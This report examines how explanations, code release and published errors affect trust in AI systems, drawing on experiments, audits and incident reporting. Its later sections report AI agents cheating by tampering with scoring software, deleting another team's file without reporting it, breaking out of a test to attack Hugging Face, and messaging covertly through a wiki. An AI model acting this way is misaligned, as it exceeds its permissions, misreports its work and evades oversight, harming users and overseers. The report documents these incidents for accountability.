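Releasing code and training data affects trust mainly through what readers do with the material. A widow who got her electricity discount after Civio reported BOSCO's mistake might think better of the system even if she had never heard of a functional analysis. Surveys like Grimmelikhuijsen's can measure how much the promise of access reassures people, but not how they would feel after experts had used that access for five years.

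Field experiments on release are hard to run. A lender can send different letters to different applicants, but once it publishes its code, everyone has access. It could randomly choose which applicants to tell about the release, but that would again test the announcement. Researchers could instead compare agencies that published their code at different times, though those agencies would probably differ in other ways. The case against release as a way to build trust therefore depends heavily on surveys that leave out its main benefit.

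### When any explanation will do

The Dutch police use an algorithm to assess reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops, according to ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021). Grimmelikhuijsen and his colleagues built a mock version, tested it on representative samples of citizens, and reported the results in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025).

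Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues' first experiment had 717 participants. Some got a procedural explanation of how the system works, some got a rationale for its recommendation, and some got both. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 participants, tested a directive explanation, which gives specific instructions for getting the result the person wanted. The researchers concluded that explanations in any form increase trust. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, regardless of what the explanation contains.

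This is convenient for the police but a problem for anyone who wants calibrated trust. If people mainly reward the effort of explaining, a false or empty explanation may produce as much trust as a true one. Testing this requires an extra group that gets an empty explanation, such as "we made this recommendation by analysing your information". Malin Eiband and colleagues did this in 2019 with a food recommendation app. The empty explanations led to about as much trust as the real ones, although only 30 people took part.

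In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found that merely believing they could get an explanation of an algorithm made people feel that they understood it. The belief gave them a sense of power, which they mistook for understanding. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The effect depended partly on whether they thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm better.

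A lender could therefore gain trust by adding a link labelled "Why was I refused?" that hardly anyone opened. A public code repository that few people read might also increase trust, although Ostinelli and colleagues studied explanations, not code. An organisation that offers either should record how many people use it and what they do next, because the trust it gains may have little to do with the contents.

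*Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) found a smaller effect in a survey of nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy. Each respondent judged six systems, in areas ranging from health to online shopping. Everyone read a neutral description, and the researchers tested the effect of adding a non-technical explanation of how the system worked. The explanation made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the systems, mainly by improving their attitudes to the systems and less by changing their beliefs about them. Privacy concerns persisted.

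One would expect that pattern if an explanation makes a good impression without teaching people much. It may also be reasonable to keep worrying about privacy after learning how a system works, since clearly explaining how a company uses people's data does not reduce the amount it holds.

### Understanding without trust

Conversely, an explanation can teach people a good deal about a system without changing how much they trust it. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to study an algorithm for admitting students to a master's programme. It was a linear model, like the invented credit scorer, but with 15 inputs.

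Participants in the control group saw only a list of the inputs. The other four groups each used a different version of an explanation. The first version had a bar chart of how much each input contributed to the result. The second let participants change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, so they could find their own counterfactuals. The third had both features, and the fourth showed only a set of example applicants with the algorithm's decisions.

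Everyone then took a 12-question quiz, with questions such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers. People who had both the chart and the adjustable inputs averaged 7.5, though they spent about seven minutes longer. Overall, being able to change the inputs added two correct answers, and seeing the chart added one. People who had seen the chart did not feel they understood the algorithm any better, perhaps because the chart made them aware of how complicated it was.

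Trust differed little between the groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, the control group averaged 4.46, and the other groups averaged 0.02 to 0.24 points higher, differences that could easily be due to chance. People who were more familiar with technology trusted the algorithm more, whichever version they saw.

The participants' comments suggest why. One thought the algorithm was reliable but was "uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others said that it could not recognise exceptional cases, or that they would want to make their case to an admissions officer in person. A better bar chart would not answer these objections, which concern whether a machine should decide at all. Pamuk would say that such people need a justification for using the system. Some participants also distrusted the algorithm because the researchers had hidden the names of a few inputs for the quiz.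 All five groups saw these unnamed inputs, so the inputs cannot explain why the groups had similar levels of trust, but they may have lowered trust in every group.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, measured reliance instead. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a city would rent out in a particular hour, given the weather, the time and the type of day. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. They could use the help of a model that they knew was off by 80 bikes on average. Half also saw graphs of how each input affected the model's predictions.

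Of the participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. Only 180 people made this choice, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 18. The experiment therefore shows that the graphs had no dramatic effect, though they may have had a smaller one.

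Control made a much clearer difference. When people could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged. This confirmed a result that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2018. Bohlen and colleagues point out that an adjustment changes the result directly, whereas a graph helps only if people make the effort to use it. Participants saw the graphs once, before they knew they would have to choose.

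Explanations may affect trust even less when the user is an experienced professional. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a mock algorithm on 124 Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This may protect the public when the algorithm is wrong and the officer is right, but it also means that a fair algorithm is unlikely to correct a biased officer, even with an explanation.

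Transparency can also reduce people's trust in an AI tool, as Philipp Schmidt, Felix Biessmann and Timm Teubner found in a 2020 experiment. They gave people a machine-learning tool to help them classify texts, and varied how much information they got about its predictions.

### Disappointed students

In 2016, René Kizilcec of Stanford University studied people who had a stake in the result. *How Much Information?* traces the idea to a university class in which some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. Students were comforted when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but they were upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades.

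Kizilcec recreated this in an online course where students graded one another's essays. Software adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, generous or careless graders. He randomly gave 103 students one of three messages with their grade:

1. The low-transparency message was one sentence, which said that this was the grade they had received from their peers.
2. The medium-transparency message also explained that a statistical procedure had corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy.
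3. The high-transparency message included this explanation, the grades that each peer had given, and how the software had adjusted them.

The students had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could tell who was disappointed. He counted anyone whose own grade was more than two points above the one they received. The average levels of trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, were:

| Transparency | Grade lower than expected | Grade roughly as expected |
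|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With the shortest message, disappointed students trusted the system much less than satisfied ones. Explaining the procedure closed this gap, but adding the individual grades reopened it. Kizilcec concluded that designers should provide neither too little transparency nor too much.

This study does not firmly show that too much information destroys trust, though it is often cited as evidence for that. Each average in the table comes from only about 17 students. The gap closed partly because satisfied students who got the medium message had a lower average than those who got the short one, and that difference may be due to chance. Kizilcec's measure of trust also combined questions about fairness and accuracy with one about how well students understood the grading, so a message could raise "trust" just by being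 clear.

The high-transparency message may also have lowered trust for a good reason. A student who learns that her peers gave her essay 9, 8 and 3 sees that they disagreed, and she may well decide that the final grade is less certain than it looked. In that case, the individual grades gave her evidence about the system's reliability that the less detailed explanation had left out, rather than confusing her.

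### Why the results differ

Researchers use "explanation" to mean different things. Kizilcec's medium message, the descriptions used by Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, and the graphs of the bicycle model all explain how a system works in general, which in this report's terms is closer to documentation than to an explanation of one output. The most specific account in Kizilcec's experiment, which included the student's own grades, did worst. So Grimmelikhuijsen's result does not mean that more detail about a person's own case always increases trust.

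The comparison group also matters. Cheng and colleagues' control group already had a list of the inputs, and all of Boulu-Reshef and Louafi's respondents had a neutral description of each system, whereas the police experiment compared explanations with no explanation. If people mainly want some sign that an organisation is willing to explain itself, the first sentence of explanation will have the largest effect and the bar chart will add little. That would reconcile the police and admissions results fairly well.

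Bad news may also make people pay more attention. Both of Grimmelikhuijsen's scenarios involved bad news, and Kizilcec found that transparency mattered mainly to students who had done worse than they expected. Participants in the admissions experiment were judging how an algorithm treated other people, so they had no disappointment to overcome. An organisation with limited resources should probably concentrate on explaining refusals, because a person who gets a loan is unlikely to read about why.

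Some of the experiments were too small. Cheng and colleagues had about 40 people in each group, and their results are compatible with a gain in trust of half a point on the seven-point scale. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. The police experiments were much larger. In a 2025 analysis that combined 90 studies, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, a real but weak relationship that would account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Small studies of an effect this size would probably give conflicting results about whether it exists.

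An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose an explanation raises trust by one point when a system is reliable and lowers it by one point when it is not. A researcher who tested equal numbers of reliable and unreliable systems would find no average effect, even though the explanation had done what it should. Cheng and colleagues and Bohlen and colleagues each tested only one model, so they could not have detected this. The experiments on whether explanations help people catch mistakes come closer to testing it, and they give little reason to think that trust usually follows reliability this closely.

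### From survey answers to behaviour

Many of these experiments use vignettes, short invented scenarios in which respondents imagine how they would feel, and people may be bad at this. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of AI in decisions about welfare benefits. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when rewarded for accuracy. If they cannot predict how recipients feel, they probably cannot predict how they would feel in the same position. A survey of the general public may therefore be a poor guide to how people affected by a welfare algorithm feel about it.

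The same study tested a hypothetical right of appeal, which increased trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic opposition to AI. In the bicycle experiment, by contrast, a little control made many more people willing to use the model. Participants who adjusted a prediction kept control throughout and risked part of a £5 bonus, whereas someone appealing against a lost benefit has already lost the income and has to persuade the agency to restore it.

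A vignette also leaves out the history between a person and an organisation, so respondents usually have no reason to suspect that the explanation they read is false. But CK, the Austrian phone customer, would have read any further explanation from Dun & Bradstreet with its misleading first statement in mind.

Trust also doesn't always affect behaviour. A pensioner who needs the electricity discount has to go through BOSCO whatever she thinks of it, so the number of applications is weak evidence of how much people trust the program. Reliance is a better measure of trust among people who can refuse a recommendation, such as loan officers and police officers.

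A lender could test the effect of its explanations in a field experiment by randomly sending half of its refused applicants the usual list of reasons and the other half a fuller explanation, then recording what they do. Suppose 100 people in the first group dispute their refusal and 20 are right, while 200 in the second group do so and 90 are right. The share of complaints that are justified has risen from 20% to 45%, and 70 more people have had a mistake corrected, although the doubling of complaints might look like a loss of trust.

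## Publishing errors and biased outputs

Publishing an AI system's errors is a separate practice from disclosing its code and training data or explaining its decisions, because it requires neither the code nor an explanation. Someone who sees a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine can publish the answer without knowing how the model works. A loan applicant who disputes a refusal tells only the lender about the mistake, but it becomes public if she posts her refusal letter online or a newspaper publishes a hundred such letters.

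### Forms of publication

| Form | Usual publisher | What readers learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single striking output | A user or journalist | The system can make this mistake | How often it does |
| An audit with error rates by group | Researchers or a regulator | How often the system fails on a chosen set of cases, and for whom | Whether those cases resemble real use |
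| An incident report | The developer, the victim or an authority | What happened, in what order, and what damage it did | Whether it was typical |
| A developer's own test results | The developer | Results that outsiders may be unable to obtain | What the developer tested but did not publish |

Publishing a single output can be enough to get a response. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, posted a picture showing that Google's photo app had labelled photos of him and a friend "gorillas". The app became notorious, and Google apologised and blocked the label. In 2018 WIRED found that the app still would not apply the label, even to pictures of gorillas, so Google had prevented the insult without improving the app's ability to tell people from animals.

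Single outputs can also prompt someone to measure the problem. In 2020 Twitter users posted pictures in which the site's automatic cropping kept a white face and cut out a Black one. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), independent researchers and Twitter's own team both confirmed the bias, and Twitter stopped cropping most image previews this way. Twitter's team found that the software favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points relative to an even split. People who saw only the most widely shared examples would probably have guessed a much larger figure.

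### What 50 screenshots can tell you

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day. If one answer in 10,000 contains a serious error, it makes

100,000,000 / 10,000 = 10,000 errors a day.

If one in a million does, it makes

100,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 100 errors a day.

If users publish 50 screenshots of errors in one day, they have published 0.5% of the errors in the first case and half of them in the second. If the 50 screenshots had accumulated over a month, the second share would be less than 2% (50 of 3,000), which is easier to believe than half. Nobody knows what share of errors people notice and post, so the screenshots are compatible with both error rates, although one chatbot makes errors 100 times as often as the other.

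Counting screenshots over time doesn't help much. If there are 100 next month, the chatbot may have got worse, or a newspaper story may have sent people looking for mistakes. A chatbot with ten times as many users will also produce about ten times as many screenshots at the same error rate.

A random sample would settle the question. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 answers should contain about three errors, with only about a 5% chance of containing none. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance of finding none is 97%. Checking 30,000 answers at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, which a company of this size could easily afford. But only the company can draw the sample, because outsiders do not have its users' conversations.

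Even an accurate average can hide a serious problem. Suppose the better chatbot makes all 100 of its daily errors in one language, in which it gives only 50,000 answers a day. Its error rate is one in a million overall but one in 500 in that language. Fifty screenshots in that language would then be more informative than the average.

### What an error report should contain

The invented lender could publish a report like this without revealing its formula:

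> Last year we refused 10,000 applications. We chose 2,000 of them at random and checked the facts we had used against the original records. In 30 cases, we had refused the loan because we had a fact wrong. Of the 600 people in the sample who had moved in the past year, 24 were affected, compared with 6 of the other 1,400. Most of the mistakes came from payments recorded against an old address. We have offered all 30 people a loan and changed how we match bank records. We are now checking the other 8,000 refusals.

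The figure of 30 is useful because of the sample's size and how the lender chose it. Since 30 out of 2,000 is 1.5%, there were probably about 150 wrongful refusals in the whole year, and about 120 of those people have not heard from the lender yet. If the lender had looked only at refusals that people had complained about, 30 mistakes could have been nearly all of the year's mistakes or a small fraction of them.

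The report also covers severity, because it counts only mistakes that changed the decision, not misspelt names. It shows that these mistakes affected 4% of recent movers, compared with 0.4% of everyone else. It also separates compensating the 30 people from fixing the cause. The lender could fix the cause badly, and a second sample six months later would show whether the new matching worked.

The report has a large gap because it counts a refusal as wrong only if the lender had a fact wrong. Some of the other people the lender refused would have repaid, but it cannot count them because it never lent to them. A careful report should state which kinds of error the lender could not have found.

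Organisations that check large numbers of outputs often use software, which also makes mistakes. The UK's AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its test records. It compared this monitor's results with cases that people had identified, and published its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that predict a person's gender from a photo. The existing sets of test photos consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one set and 86.2% in another), so a product could score well on them even if it did badly on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore first made a new set with photos of members of parliament from African and European countries, 46.4% of whom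 had darker skin.

IBM's product was wrong about 12.1% of the faces overall, but 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and only 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. None of the three products was wrong about more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

The researchers followed a procedure from computer security, in which someone who discovers a flaw warns the company privately and publishes after a fixed period. They sent the results to the three companies in December 2017, without naming any of them in the paper, and published with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

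In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test for a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing*. They added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates were:

| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
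| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies improved most for the group they had served worst, and none became less accurate overall. Microsoft nearly eliminated the errors within about six months of the warning, although poor lighting and darker skin had seemed a possible technical excuse for them.

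The audit probably caused much of this. Microsoft and IBM both referred to it when they announced their new versions. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they may also have been improving. The named companies were under public pressure and had also been told exactly what was wrong, so it is hard to tell how much each factor helped.

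Civil rights groups and members of Congress cited the audit when they argued against police use of facial recognition. In June 2020, IBM left the market, Amazon suspended sales to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until there was a federal law. The nationwide protests over racism and policing at the time probably influenced the timing more than the audit, which was two years old.

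### Fixing only what was tested

A company can escape criticism by improving only on the published test. *Saving Face* (2020) found signs of this. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest differences between groups in guessing gender, a task on which auditors had publicly tested both companies. A 2019 US government study tested whether 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell if two photos showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, Asian and African American faces produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches as white faces. A false match can get the wrong person arrested, which is much worse than a wrong guess about someone's gender.

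A fix can also cause harm. IBM responded partly by building a more varied set of faces from photos on the website Flickr, but the people in them had never agreed to be in a facial recognition dataset.

IBM's own test results show why readers need to know which answers a tester counted. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers found 16.97%. The researchers counted every answer, but IBM counted only those its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Both figures could be correct, but a customer whose app used every answer would have seen an error rate much closer to 16.97%.

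### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for staff to investigate, and set out to avoid the kind of model Rotterdam had used. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the city consulted the people concerned, followed ethical guidelines and limited the model to 15 inputs it did not consider sensitive. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff could see how each input affected the score.

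Even so, the system wrongly singled out migrants and men too often in early tests. The city reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others, and then tried the model on real applications. This time it was biased against Dutch nationals and women. A correction that lowers one group's scores can cause this, because if staff keep investigating the same number of people, people from other groups move up the list to replace them. MIT Technology Review reported that the city concluded the system was neither fair nor effective and abandoned it. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists the system's end date as September 2023.

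In response to a public records request, the city gave reporters several versions of the model, along with data on its results for real applicants, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Rotterdam had refused to provide the equivalent results. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published their investigation in 2025, about two years after the model went out of use.

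Publicity therefore cannot have ended Smart Check. The city stopped because it had measured the errors in a pilot and was willing to act on them. Publication let other governments learn from a detailed account of the failure. They can see that a readable model and a correction for bias did not produce a fair system, and that the bias changed direction between the tests and the pilot. A city that had tested the corrected model only for bias against migrants and men might have thought it had succeeded.

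### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts submissions from the public and relies largely on news stories. The OECD has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Someone planning to buy an AI system can search these collections for failures of similar systems.

They are much less useful for comparing companies or years, for the same reason as screenshots. Journalists write about famous companies and whatever kind of failure is currently in the news. A wrongly refused loan rarely gets an article, and the person refused may not know that software was involved.

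A smaller catalogue can be compiled more carefully. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation group METR collects cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) did things they should not have done. METR explains where its cases came from. For instance, 18 came from its own tests of models that developers had shared with it, and it notes that these are not all the cheating attempts it saw. It also grades severity. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. Readers can't calculate an error rate from these cases, but they can learn that ordinary monitoring would have caught all of them.

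### Legal duties to report

Several laws now require AI developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes later laws in New York and Illinois that also cover incident reporting. The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties on providers of high-risk systems and developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

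These laws cover only a small part of what goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the incident did not meet the threshold in SB 53. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A biased credit scorer would fall far below that threshold, however many people it wrongly refused. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

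Reporting to the government is also different from publishing. California exempts these incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its emergency services office must publish an annual summary, but with the incidents anonymised and aggregated.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Independent testers can publish results that developers might not. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the software that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

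Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results for 20 models include:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
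| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be sampling error, but sampling error could explain small differences. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it nearly reaches the scores of both GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. This test alone does not give a buyer enough evidence to choose between those models.

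Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating was possible and would be noticed. Many real tasks offer no opportunity to cheat, so a score of 0.8% does not mean that the agent will cheat in 0.8% of an ordinary company's tasks. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material an agent reads.

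Gray Swan publishes the number of attempts as well as the number of failures. In a public competition in November 2026, people trying to make models misbehave succeeded 157,308 times in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. The number of successes would look alarming without the number of attempts. The success rate was 0.3% for the hardest model to break and 11.4% for the easiest. All of these people were trying to cause failures, so the rate for ordinary users would be different.

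Readers have to trust Gray Swan on some points. It keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the scenarios are fair. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to the developers it ranks.

### The incentive to stay silent

Suppose two developers each cause 200 serious errors a year. One publishes all 200, while the other admits only to the five that journalists already found. Anyone who compares the lists will think the first developer is 40 times worse. If customers and regulators react to the lists, the first developer loses business for being honest and will probably publish less next year.

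Companies may not keep voluntary promises under this pressure. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments with its models but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The attack on Hugging Face shows how serious the consequences of a public incident can be. In September, California's governor ordered new safety rules amid alarm over rogue agents (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

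California's lawsuit is about OpenAI's safeguards, though, not its disclosure of the attack. Silence would not have kept the incident secret, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. In another case, OpenAI apparently did keep quiet. Its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, and Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that the company seems to have known for many months before this came out. The delay then became a second reason to criticise OpenAI. A developer that expects someone else to find a problem may therefore do better to publish first, but many errors leave no victim who can recognise them.

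One solution is to make everyone report. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. A company whose failures are already public has an interest in making its competitors disclose theirs. Outside tests have a similar effect, since Gray Swan can test a secretive developer's product as easily as a candid one's. *Gender Shades* also named three companies at once, so each could see its competitors' results and had a reason not to be the last to improve.

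Customers can help by asking developers for error rates instead of counts. A report of 200 errors in a random sample of a million answers is useful to them because it gives a rate, which they can't work out from a report of five errors that omits the number of answers checked.

Aviation offers another approach. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. This encourages them to report near misses that nobody else would know about. However, passengers cannot use the reports to choose an airline. California's annual summary will have the same limitation, because it will describe the kinds of incident developers reported without identifying which developers had them.

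## Whether publishing errors lowers public trust

People usually trust an AI system less after learning that it makes mistakes. Whether that is a reason not to publish the mistakes depends on how reliable the system is, how much people trusted it before, and what they would use instead.

### The case against publicity

If newspapers publish a program's mistakes and nobody publishes those of the people it would replace, readers may go back to relying on those people even if they make more mistakes. This imbalance is likely because a program keeps records, while a loan officer who misjudges one applicant a week leaves little trace of it. One fault in a program can also produce thousands of similar errors, which makes a good news story.

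If publishing errors lowered public trust, the harm could be serious. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. If a hospital gave up a good diagnostic tool after one widely reported mistake, some patients would suffer from errors the tool would have prevented, but no newspaper would report those errors as a result of the original coverage.

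According to *Off the Mark* (Mueller, Kuester and von Janda, 2022), earlier marketing researchers found that consumers react worse to an algorithm's error if the algorithm uses machine learning. They therefore advised companies not to publicise that their algorithms used it.

### The case against concealment

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which depends on whether someone is competent, honest and reliable. In a 2013 talk she argued that simply wanting more trust is a mistake. She said people should trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, which requires evidence they can judge for themselves and knowing what they are trusting someone to do. For example, she might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

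On this view, a company that hides errors to preserve trust harms the people who trust it. They keep using the product where it fails, and those already harmed don't know they have reason to complain.

If a company hides an error and it comes out anyway, people have a second reason to distrust the company. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused it of misrepresenting what had happened. Cruise disputed this, but in November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month. The business was also expensive and the injuries were severe, so it is hard to say how much the concealment contributed to that decision.

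Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found in a 2005 experiment that people considered a company more credible if it revealed a crisis itself than if they heard about it from someone else. But a company deciding whether to publish an error also has to consider the chance that nobody else will find it. If publishing costs €10 million in lost business and getting caught costs €40 million, concealment is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 25%. O'Neill's argument still applies then, because it doesn't depend on the company getting caught.

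### When less trust is better

A hypothetical app tells people whether they qualify for a benefit. It is right 98% of the time for employees and 70% for self-employed people, and the two groups are the same size. People in either group who work it out from the official guide are right 85% of the time.

| Who uses the app | Employees | Self-employed people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 98% | 70% | 84% |
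| Only employees | 98% | 85% | 91.5% |
| Nobody | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Only self-employed people | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |

The best result comes when the self-employed people stop trusting the app and the employees keep trusting it. If everyone abandoned it, they would still do slightly better than if everyone relied on it.

In practice, only some people in each group will stop. If a share p of employees and a share q of self-employed people do so, then

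average accuracy = 84 − 6.5p + 7.5q.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a few of the app's worst answers, and 40% of each group stop using it. Average accuracy rises only from 84% to 84.4%. If an auditor instead publishes the error rate for each group, and 10% of employees and 60% of self-employed people stop, accuracy rises to about 87.9%. Use of the app falls by 40% in the first case and 35% in the second, so a survey of only whether people still used the app would miss most of the difference between the two cases.

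Whether lower trust is a problem depends on how well people would do without the system. If people were right only 60% of the time on their own and an app was right more often, anyone who stopped using the app would do worse. Even an accurate report of the app's errors could then cause harm by leading people to give it up.

Publication may also lead the maker to fix the fault, as it did after *Gender Shades*. If the app became 95% accurate for self-employed people and everyone used it, average accuracy would be 96.5%. If the self-employed never came back, the average would stay at 91.5%, and distrust that was sensible before the fix would now leave them worse off.

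### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known evidence against publicizing errors comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five experiments, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how past students had ranked in their class, using information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

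The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first saw how accurate the model's predictions were for 15 students, the second made their own predictions for 15 students and saw how accurate they were, the third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the correct value.

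People would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing their own predictions, but those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. They also had less confidence in it, averaging 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 if they had seen only the model's results, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

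Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, although people's errors on this task were almost twice as large as the model's. They also found it when participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain it. Across the five experiments, people who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

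The effect was not always large. In the biggest experiment, with 1,036 participants, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its results and 55% if they had.

That experiment also provides some evidence in favour of publishing errors. Seeing the model's errors made people's beliefs about it more accurate, even though it made their choices worse. The model ranked 6 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen no results guessed about 30, while people who had seen the model's results guessed about 15.

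This may be partly because participants saw the results one at a time and had to work out for themselves whether the model or the human was doing better. A published audit can show both error rates side by side, but Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether that would help.

Later research suggests two reasons for the aversion. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people assume algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from their mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn made people less reluctant to take its advice. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggesting that people will risk a very bad forecast for a better chance of an excellent one, which they think human forecasters offer. If Reich and colleagues are right, a company that publishes an error should also publish what it changed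 and how the new version performed when retested.

### Biased results and credible training data

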